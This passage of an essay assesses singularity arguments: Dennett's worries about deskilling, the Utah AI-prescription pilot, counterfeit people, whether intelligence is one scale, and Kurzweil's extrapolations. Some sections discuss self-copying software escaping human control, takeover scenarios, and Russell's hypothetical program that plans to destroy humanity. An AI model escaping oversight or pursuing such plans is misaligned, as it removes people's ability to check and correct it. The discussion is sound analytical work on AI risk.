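The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The software did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate while they had it. They may have hardly relied on it, in which case it would not have eroded their skills. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

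Outside medicine, researchers have found that using AI can lower people's unaided performance within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, paid people to solve fraction problems and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. Then they took the assistant away without warning. In the larger of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, those who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked without it. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused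 the loss, but the groups had performed about equally well on a test beforehand.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People's later performance was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked for help. Sessions this short show that people who skip practice miss its benefits, but they can't show that skilled people lose abilities over years of relying on a machine, as Dennett feared.

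The tool's benefits may also outweigh a loss of skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with the software and 36.7 percent without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Even if the software caused the whole 6-point fall in Poland, a clinic would still find adenomas in more examinations than if it had never adopted the software, as long as the software worked in more than 6/(6 + 8), or about 43 percent, of them. The two figures come from different patients, so the calculation is only a rough illustration, but it explains why dependence is tempting. A clinic whose software fails for a day can postpone its appointments, whereas Dennett feared for a society that relies on such systems for nearly everything and loses many of them at once.

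### Who answers for the decision

Dennett's slogan in 2019 was that people want "smart tools, intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues". He thought AI was nowhere near being able to answer for a decision, so a person had to remain responsible.

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that tests how little a clinician needs to do when software prescribes medicine. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how patients scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health and fill in a medical history. The software rates the acne, picks a medicine and sends the pharmacy a prescription that carries a clinician's name, although no clinician wrote it.

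The checks become lighter in stages. At first, a physician reviews every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. After the first 100 patients, the software issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After another 400, a physician checks a sample of at least 10 percent monthly. The company must also report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours and disclose how often the software agrees with the reviewing doctors, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

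So far, Utah's acne pilot is close to the opposite of what Dennett feared. The software can choose only from eight creams and gels, for adults with mild to moderate acne, and the state has arranged to evaluate its performance. Objections have also had some effect. When Utah let another company's AI renew existing prescriptions, the state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it. The state kept that program but removed two drugs from its list, and it let the board choose a physician to oversee the reviews in the acne pilot.

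The risk lies in extending the software to other medical decisions. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla eventually wants its system to handle a much wider range of them, and that the system agreed with doctors in more than 96 percent of cases in the company's internal tests. Suppose the software was wrong in all the other cases. A doctor who checks one prescription in ten at random will miss nine in ten of those mistakes, except in cases the software refers to a doctor. With acne cream, the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Relying on the same checks for heart drugs would be reckless, and a good record with creams would not show that the software was ready to prescribe heart drugs.

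People have a financial reason to accept fewer checks. The app costs about $5 a month, while a typical visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the director of the state's AI office also mentions long waits and a shortage of health workers. Chalmers predicted this kind of pressure in 2019, arguing against Dennett that the incentives to take humans out of the loop would be very hard to resist. Dennett replied that if this was inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed", because people could give machines "more autonomy than they can handle".

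Chalmers's argument therefore counts against Dennett's hope that AI will remain a tool, but it supports his fear that people will trust machines beyond their competence. Companies that remove people from decisions to save time and money may well do so before the machines are ready.

The law could add to the pressure. Dennett expected courts to punish doctors who defied a machine, but Sánchez describes the law as less settled, with doctors possibly liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI who commented on the Polish study for Science Media Centre España, thought that doctors who might have to defend overruling an AI could find it less risky to agree with it. If enough of them did, the machine would be making the decisions that doctors signed.

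### Counterfeit people

Dennett had long disliked machines that pose as people. In 2019 he regretted that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human, had rewarded deception. He also called the humanlike manner of assistants such as Siri "false advertising". In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, he made such impersonation his main warning about AI.

Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* presents the core of the argument. AI lets anyone make "counterfeit people", programs that can pass for human online and, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. Even if people learn to detect the fakes, they will trust one another less. Whoever controls the fakes can exploit people's fears to win support for policies that expose them to more manipulation, or people may stop paying attention. Either outcome harms democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed.

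He wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the watermarks that would identify them. His model was the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many photocopiers are programmed to detect and not copy. One weakness of the comparison is that the pattern marks genuine banknotes, whereas Dennett's watermark would mark the fakes. If even one developer left it out, a missing watermark would no longer show that a message came from a person. He admitted that the system would not be foolproof and would depend on device manufacturers cooperating.

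Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett's own philosophy undermined the proposal. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps predict its behavior. These readers asked what makes a chatbot counterfeit if treating it as a person is useful. Other readers answered that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. A program could have beliefs in his sense without being conscious, and a ban on impersonating humans would make sense in any case.

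By the fall of 2023, Dennett was also worried about losing control of the software itself. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he argued that anything that copies itself accurately, with occasional mutations, will evolve. People keep animals domesticated by controlling their reproduction. Rats and pigeons live among people but reproduce without that control, and he believed some software already did the same. He said "we're toast" unless people act quickly.

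Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the Atlantic essay alarmist and out of keeping with Dennett's "rather sunny disposition". Dennett accepted the label and kept up the warning for the rest of his life. In *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (Carter, 2024), held shortly before his death in April 2024, he said that AI "could signal the end of human civilisation".

This warning resembles the story that Dennett had compared to an urban legend. It is plausible, has a terrifying ending and comes from a famous person. He told Tufts Now that he would be grateful to anyone who could show that he was wrong, which puts the burden of proof on doubters. He had one advantage over proponents of the singularity, because convincing fakes already existed. But whether such fakes lead to the collapse of civilization depends on how people respond. They might stop trusting anyone, or they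 might rely more on people and institutions they can check, and his argument gives little reason to expect the worse outcome.

### Whether the singularity is a distraction

Chalmers answered the original charge of distraction by arguing that a 1 percent chance of a singularity would justify having a hundred people think about it, which would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. His answer works well for researchers, who can specialize, but less well for legislators and voters, who can follow only a few subjects at a time.

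However, the charge holds only if attention to superintelligence reduces attention to misplaced trust and lost skills, and Dennett offered no evidence that it did. *Brainrot* (2026) supports part of his case by arguing that deskilling is an overlooked risk of AI. But people could overlook deskilling for other reasons, such as that the harm is gradual and the evidence is mixed. *Brainrot* cites a trial of almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better at unfamiliar data science tasks, and a study of 52 novice programmers in which those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at debugging.

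The two dangers also have more in common than the charge implies. A superintelligent machine would not need to seize power if people had already handed it over through a series of sensible decisions. Whether a machine is clueless or far cleverer than its makers, people would want to be able to check its work and take decisions back. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore has good reason to care about the problem Dennett raised. His best argument for putting it first was that he expected dependence on machines to make society fragile long before superintelligence arrived.

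Dennett's signature on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction is easier to reconcile with some parts of his 2015 essay than with others. He denied in the essay that the real danger was machines more intelligent than people, and the statement did not commit him to the opposite view. Software that copied itself, evolved and escaped control would not have to be superintelligent, and Dennett had already said in 2019 that people would not be in control of systems that developed in this way.

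The charge of distraction is harder to reconcile with the signature, because the statement is itself a warning about AI. Someone who agrees with it can still think one extinction scenario gets too much attention, but they can't dismiss extinction warnings in general as a distraction.

Dennett could have changed his view between 2015 and 2023 without being inconsistent, since the technology had changed a great deal. He told Tufts Now that he had not anticipated large language models such as ChatGPT. But in that interview, months after signing, he still ranked the loss of trust between people first among the dangers of AI.

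## Whether intelligence is one quantity that machines could keep raising

Dennett's one concrete objection to Chalmers's argument is that a human measure of intelligence would distort what it measured. This threatens every premise, because AI, AI+ and AI++ are points on a scale of intelligence, and under premise 3 each machine exceeds its maker by some ratio. If there is no such scale, it is unclear what quantity would grow in an intelligence explosion.

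### Whether the scale exists

Chalmers replied that a human-centered measure would still capture something humans care about. If machines far surpassed humans on it, the consequences would be enormous, whatever the measure left out. He added that the argument might work just as well with a less human-centered measure.

His reply helps with choosing which abilities to measure, but it doesn't supply the ratios. IQ scores, for instance, only rank people against one another. Test designers set the average at 100 and space the other scores around it, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, and "10 percent more intelligent" has no meaning in IQ points. Walsh points out that whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale, because an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If three successive chess programs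 examine a thousand, a million and a billion positions per second, and each thousandfold gain in speed adds 600 points to the program's chess rating, then speed grows exponentially from one program to the next while the rating grows linearly.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, ran into the same ambiguity. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he recalls asking Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels, each taking exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Exponential effort therefore produces steady improvement. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

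A proponent can avoid the ambiguity by measuring something with natural units, such as how long researchers take to halve the computation needed for a fixed task. If each halving takes less time than the one before, progress is speeding up whatever scale is used. But this measures only one kind of progress in AI and doesn't show how intelligent the machines are in general.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize that tendency with a number called *g*, the general factor of intelligence, which is a candidate for a general scale. Pinker defends *g* as a way of comparing people, so the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why it shouldn't extend past the highest human scores. In a reply that Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful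 engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could build a supervehicle by extrapolating from it. He added that computers of the 1970s could already recall strings of digits far better than any person, but that this didn't help them drive a car or cure cancer.

Pinker's argument about *g* is sound, since abilities that go together in human brains need not go together in machines that work differently. He went further and compared superintelligence to "superpower", a collection of abilities such as flight and X-ray vision that belong together only in comic books. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century skeptic could have said much the same about the computer, asking why anyone would expect one device to play music, carry conversations, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. By 2026 a single general-purpose AI model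 could write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, so Aaronson's comparison has held up better than Pinker's.

### A ladder or many separate skills

Kelly sees a mind as a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He rejects a single ranking that puts mice below people and superintelligent machines above them. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic.

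Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought this conclusion was plainly wrong. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, his reply on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of a center fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw and hit. These are separate skills, but every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and is therefore a better center fielder. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being better at every component of intelligence.

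This kind of comparison can't rank two minds when each is better at something, as with the person and the squirrel. It also requires a list of the components of intelligence. A reader of Felten's post objected that people know what skills a center fielder needs but have no comparable list for intelligence. Without one, nobody could confirm that a machine was better at every component. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one kind of thinking after another. His reply defends the idea of a superintelligent machine but makes its arrival look less like a sudden break.

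Kelly's further reason to expect no overall winner is that engineers always have to trade one ability against another. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs and none of them very well. But a general-purpose machine only has to beat people, not the best specialized machine at each task. Human brains involve compromises too, and a machine's makers can give it far more computing power than a skull can hold. Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum possible intelligence. Aaronson's answer to Pinker applies here. The width of the birth canal and the body's limited supply of energy restricted the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected it for advanced mathematics, so it would be surprising if it were close to the physical limit.

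So far, the record supports Kelly's view of intelligence as separate skills better than it supports his doubts about how far machines can go. The program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, in 2016, and the reigning champion Ke Jie in 2017. According to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, some experts had predicted that this wouldn't happen until 2097, if ever. Yet AlphaGo could only play Go. The AI researcher François Chollet later designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. He intended it as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In a 2025 comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet wrote that a system that fails the test has almost no ability to adapt. Machines were beating the world's best Go players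 years before any machine passed it.

With abilities this uneven, no single date marks the arrival of human-level AI. A machine can be far above people in some respects and still below them in others, so Chalmers's AI and AI+ may overlap for years. Whether an intelligence explosion could begin during that time depends on which abilities the machine already has.

### Strong at chess, weak at design

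Suppose a skilled person scores 10 at chess and 10 at designing AI systems. One machine scores 1,000 at chess and 0 at design. Its average score is 500, fifty times the person's, but it will never start an intelligence explosion because it can't design anything. A second machine scores only 1 at chess but 11 at design. Its average is 6, below the person's. Now suppose, as Chalmers does, that each machine can build a successor 10 percent better at design. The second machine builds one that scores 12.1 at design, which builds one that scores 13.3. After 48 successors the design score passes 1,000, a hundred times the human level, while the chess score may still be 1.

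The explosion therefore requires only that machines become good at AI research and use that ability to build machines that are better at it, not that intelligence be a single quantity. In the 2019 debate that Brockman transcribed, Chalmers defined intelligence broadly, as the ability to achieve a very wide range of goals, but he singled out the capacity to design AI when he described this loop. His 2010 paper makes the same point in general terms. It applies his proportionality thesis to an unspecified capacity, G, and then assumes that gains in G bring gains in other abilities that people care about.

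The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version of this argument and criticized it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He complained that Chalmers had answered a question about measurement by linking an unspecified quantity to an unspecified set of abilities through an unspecified mathematical function. Chalmers did leave all three open, but AI research is an obvious candidate for the quantity, and progress in it is easier to measure than intelligence is.

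Narrowing the argument in this way answers Dennett and Kelly, but it leaves the proponent with a much weaker conclusion. The loop in the example ends with a machine that is extremely good at designing AI. Superintelligence in Chalmers's sense, which exceeds human intelligence as ours exceeds a mouse's, follows only if that skill carries over to medicine, engineering, persuasion and other fields. It may well carry over, since a better designer of AI can build systems that learn other subjects. But this is an extra premise, and Kelly doubts that thinking can replace experiments in fields such as medicine.

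The narrower argument also has less evidence behind it. Winning at Go or passing a medical exam does not in itself bring a machine closer to starting the loop, so most of the famous milestones in AI are weak evidence for the argument unless they reflect an ability that also helps with research. Good avoided this problem by making skill at machine design part of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Anyone who drops that definition must show separately that machines are becoming good at AI research. Such research takes several skills, including having ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging which results to trust, and a machine that lacks one of them still needs people for that part of the work.

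Walsh considers a version of this point one of the strongest arguments against the singularity. He accuses Chalmers of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A program can learn to understand text or prove identities without being able to improve its own learning algorithm. In 2016 he observed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but that the improvements to deep learning had come from people, not from better speech recognition. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad similarly thinks that Chalmers conflates the capability to design with intelligence.

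In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh's arguments one by one. On this point, he replied that a superintelligence outperforms humans in every domain by definition, so it must also outperform them at AI research. This reply relies on Good's definition and has the same weakness, because it describes a machine that already exists without explaining how anyone could build it. Yampolskiy seems to have recognized this, as he admitted that nobody knows whether intelligence can keep improving in this way and called Walsh's objection probably the strongest of all.

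Walsh's example from speech recognition is now out of date, because leading AI companies use their systems to help develop the next ones. His distinction still matters, since a system can help with research without being able to carry it forward without people.

### Whether a mind can outgrow its body and culture

Some critics doubt that an ability such as AI research could grow inside a machine. Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on an organism's constant interaction with the outside world through its senses and movements. On this view, a closed system would lack what it needs to become more intelligent. He does expect superhuman intelligence, but from a "Global Brain", a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies.

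Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can build them in. They can give an AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. He conceded that simulating the surroundings too would take more resources than simulating a brain alone. His timescale of centuries allows for that, but needing more resources would be a serious problem for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion within months.

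Chollet made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky's long answer, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the same year, quotes much of the essay. Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, and that humans are specialized in being human just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

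Coin flips illustrate the theorem. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is as likely to be tails as heads. No prediction method, however sophisticated, can be right more than half the time on average.

Yudkowsky's answer was that the real world has patterns, and that some methods can pick up more of them than others can. He compared several ways of predicting flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works perfectly for one particular biased coin and badly for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability of heads on the next flip at

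(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67 percent. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it can't detect a pattern in the order of the flips. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, its estimate for heads settles near one-third, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly.

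As the theorem requires, none of these methods wins on every conceivable sequence. But Laplace's rule succeeds in more real situations than the fixed rule does, and a person succeeds in more of them than Laplace's rule does. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans have the most of it. This reply seems decisive against Chollet's use of the theorem. It also gives the proponent a rough ordering of minds that doesn't depend on any one skill, although the ordering has no units.

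Chollet's remaining arguments rely on observation. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language, which suggested to him that a brain gets most of its intelligence from the surrounding culture. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few ideas to work with. Yudkowsky answered that children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection for brains that could manage without them. That doesn't mean an engineer couldn't design one, or that an artificial mind would need as many years of experience as a child does.

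Large language models have since provided a more direct test of this. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them much of a culture's knowledge without a childhood or a body. Chollet was right that a mind needs what a culture has accumulated, but a machine can evidently absorb a great deal of it in a few months. Some of these models have also proved new theorems, so they can do more than repeat existing knowledge.

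Chollet also argued that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else found impossible and would take over the world, as some people fear AI will. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so comparing them reveals little about what a very different mind could do. In the same way, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that no human can reach the Moon.

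Yudkowsky's favorite example was AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. It started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game over many generations. He saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake the human understanding of science in the same way.

The Go example refutes the general claim that a single system can never outdo the accumulated knowledge of a civilization, but it shows much less about a field where each test is expensive. A Go program can play millions of games cheaply, and the rules determine who won each one. An AI researcher who wants to know whether an idea works may have to train a large model, which is slow and expensive, and may then disagree with colleagues about what the result means.

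Chollet made that general claim about AI itself. He wrote that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that an individual AI, like an individual human, will not be able to create something greater than itself. Yudkowsky recalled that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Groups of people combine their thinking inefficiently because they can only communicate by talking and writing, and copies of a machine might do it much better. But Kasparov relied on centuries of chess theory worked out by other people, so his victory doesn't show that one mind can beat a crowd without drawing on a civilization's knowledge.

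Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what existing examples of self-improvement imply for machines. Chollet argued that self-improvement is already common, since better factory robots help make better factory robots and invested money earns more money to invest. Science was his clearest example, and he judged its progress to be roughly linear. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops run at very different speeds, and gave the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb as an example of a fast one. He broadly agreed that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single machine to have that problem.

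### Faster dogs and harder problems

Walsh argues that faster hardware won't by itself make a program more intelligent. He uses Vinge's example of a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. Yampolskiy gives three replies of uneven strength. He notes that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher, and that an Intel 286 processor could not recognize live speech while a faster chip can. He also suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, though he admits this is speculation until someone can test it on a simulated dog.

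Chalmers's and Yudkowsky's arguments don't depend on what a faster dog could do. Chalmers relies on speed only after machines can already design AI better than people can, and speeding up a researcher is much more useful than speeding up a dog. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster than normal. He guessed that progress might be only fifty times faster, because their computers would not have sped up with them, but that would still fit half a century of research into a year. Walsh's example does weaken predictions of superintelligence that are based only on computers getting faster.

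Walsh also questions why reaching human intelligence should set off an explosion. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than they had believed, and human intelligence is one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upward. Proponents sometimes answer that humans are special because they alone can design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this assumes the conclusion, since nobody knows yet whether humans, or even a superhuman machine, would be intelligent enough to build a machine that could start the process.

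Yampolskiy defends the human threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple kind of computer called a Turing machine could calculate anything a person could calculate by following rules with unlimited time and paper. Human intelligence would then be special because it matches a universal machine. But an ordinary laptop is also a universal machine, apart from its limited memory, and it doesn't start an intelligence explosion. Kelly makes the related point that the thesis ignores how long a calculation takes, which often determines whether the answer is useful.

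A simpler defense is that humans currently design AI, so a machine that surpasses them at this work can improve on what they would have built next. The relevant level is that of the best human AI researchers, and it matters only because they now do the designing. Progress could therefore change once machines pass that level, but this doesn't show that the change would be a runaway one, so Walsh's doubts about that remain.

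His argument from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require, is that some problems stay hard however fast the computer is. Suppose that solving a puzzle with n pieces takes 2^n steps, and that a machine can solve a puzzle of at most 50 pieces in an hour. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can manage about 60 pieces, and one a million times faster about 70. Computing power has grown exponentially, but the size of the largest solvable puzzle has grown only linearly. For some problems the number of steps rises even faster. Others are undecidable, which means that no computer program can solve every case, however long it runs.

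Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that plenty of solvable ones exist at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer, but he is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits. They can't solve undecidable problems either, and computer scientists don't expect them to make the hardest 2^n puzzles easy. Walsh concedes that the worst cases are often not the ones that matter, since AI programs usually look for good approximate solutions. Human researchers have also improved AI for decades under the same mathematical limits. The argument therefore rules out a machine that can solve everything, but not one that is far better than people at most things. It also gives a reason to expect some abilities to improve slowly even while computing power grows quickly. Walsh's other objection about difficulty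 is that AI research itself may get harder, with each improvement harder to find than the last.

### Whether a machine without consciousness could have aims

The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014, objected that computers have no intelligence of any kind. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his conclusion that such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle thought that people design computers to behave as if they had beliefs and desires, but that nothing psychological is going on inside them. He saw no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up on their own, because he thought a machine that isn't conscious can't really want to destroy anyone.

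Searle accepted, for many purposes, the obvious reply that only behavior matters. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, an online discussion of his review, a reader quotes him asking who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess. He insisted on consciousness only when the worry was about malicious motives. Designing a better AI system seems to belong with flying and chess, so Searle's objection applies to the takeover in Dennett's definition of the singularity rather than to the intelligence explosion.

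Even there, Russell thinks consciousness doesn't matter. In *Human Compatible* he asks the reader to imagine examining a computer program and finding that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program carries out a plan that defeats its opponent. Learning that the program will also be conscious doesn't change this prediction, which came from reading the code, so Russell concludes that what matters is "competence, not consciousness".

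The danger doesn't require malice either. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Russell's explanation of how a machine could do harm while pursuing exactly the objective its designers gave it. If the objective includes only some of the things people care about, the machine may push the others to extremes. For example, a system designed only to shorten car journeys would have no reason to keep cars at a safe speed. Bostrom had also left consciousness out of his definition of superintelligence, so Searle was attacking an assumption Bostrom hadn't made.

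Russell's argument shows that a machine without consciousness could be dangerous, but not that one is likely to be. How likely it is depends on how competent machines become, what objectives people give them and how much control people keep. Searle's point is a useful objection to films in which a computer becomes conscious and starts to hate its makers, a story that doesn't follow from Good's or Chalmers's reasoning.

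## Extrapolated trends and dated predictions

Proponents of the singularity have to say what will grow, how fast, and for how long. Chalmers allowed centuries. Kurzweil predicted specific years by measuring past trends and extending them, so his dates depend on those trends continuing.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Both use the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage takes less time than the one before. Engineers, for example, use computers to design faster computers. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but inventors then switch to another and the growth continues. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.

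Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. His figure follows if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. The ten decades then run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the rate of 2000, which adds up to 20,460 years. His estimate of the doubling rate is doubtful, however, because "progress" in general has no unit.

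Kurzweil plotted the computing power, in calculations per second, that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, from the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. On a logarithmic scale, his points curved upward, showing faster-than-exponential growth. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and to about one year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covered only integrated circuits, the last of five technologies on the chart, after electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

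He explained the curve with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to W, and that people add to W in proportion to the computing power they have. Then

dW/dt = kW,

and W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(at), the equation becomes

dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W.

Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. It is faster than exponential growth but, unlike a hyperbola, stays finite at every date. The model assumes that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of useful knowledge, which falling research productivity would contradict.

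### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's most famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plots major events since the origin of life by how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. The gap is two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps getting shorter toward the present.

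Critics objected that Kurzweil had picked the events on his chart. It treats the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone but gives the computer and the personal computer one each, and merging those two would lengthen the gaps at the recent end. Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists of key events, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined events formed a thicker line with the same slope. He also cited the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events into 28 clusters and found the same pattern. Modis had compiled two of the fifteen lists and later became one of Kurzweil's firmest critics.

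The fifteen lists address the complaint about one man's taste, but all the compilers could share a bias toward recent events, which people know more about and find more important. Suppose someone picks one notable event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago. The gaps are 900 years and 90 years, so history seems to have sped up tenfold. A monk who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found the same trend, with the gaps shrinking to nothing in 1500. Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2006, arguing that such a chart puts the singularity at "now" whenever anyone draws it.

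A related objection came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Kurzweil wrote of the "knee" of the curve, where slow growth seems to turn explosive. An exponential curve has no such place. Moving along it by one doubling time has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis by a factor of two, so the bend appears wherever the person drawing the chart puts it. Kurzweil could answer that a particular height may still matter for some outside reason, such as what might happen to people when computers match the human brain. He would then have to defend the comparison between computers and brains separately, because the shape of the curve doesn't support it.

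Neither Kelly's objection nor the complaint about milestones does much damage to the chart of 49 machines, which uses a fixed unit.

### Exponentials that turn out to be S-curves

Modis's main charge was that Kurzweil had mistaken the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. Growth along an S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function,

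N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date at which N reaches half of K. The percentage growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − N/K).

When N is 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows 1 percent more slowly than an exponential would. At a tenth of the ceiling it grows 10 percent more slowly, and at the midpoint half as fast. Real data are rarely precise enough to reveal a 10 percent slowdown, yet something that has reached a tenth of its ceiling can double at most three more times.

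Kurzweil accepted that the growth of every particular technology follows an S-curve, levelling off like a rabbit population that reaches a new continent and multiplies until the food runs out. He argued that computing as a whole does not level off because a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, as had happened at least four times. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

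His reply explains the past well but is weaker as a forecast, because four successful handovers don't guarantee a fifth, and a chain of S-curves can add up to one large S-curve. Nanotube computers did not arrive on schedule. Chipmakers instead kept improving silicon and designed chips for the arithmetic that neural networks need.

But the S-curve objection doesn't establish when progress will level off, or how high. Kurzweil agreed that physics sets a ceiling, but estimated that it was a couple of centuries away. If AI's abilities level off only after they are a thousand times greater than any human's, the singularity will have happened anyway. To make a forecast from the objection, a critic needs evidence of where the ceiling is, and the early part of a curve provides almost none.

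### The day the population became infinite

The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites as a warning shows how long a false trend can look true. Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, and two colleagues published it in the journal *Science* as a formula that fitted estimates going back about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper published in *Science* in 1960, fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of past world population. The formula's denominator reaches zero on the date in the title, which makes the predicted population infinite. When that day passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

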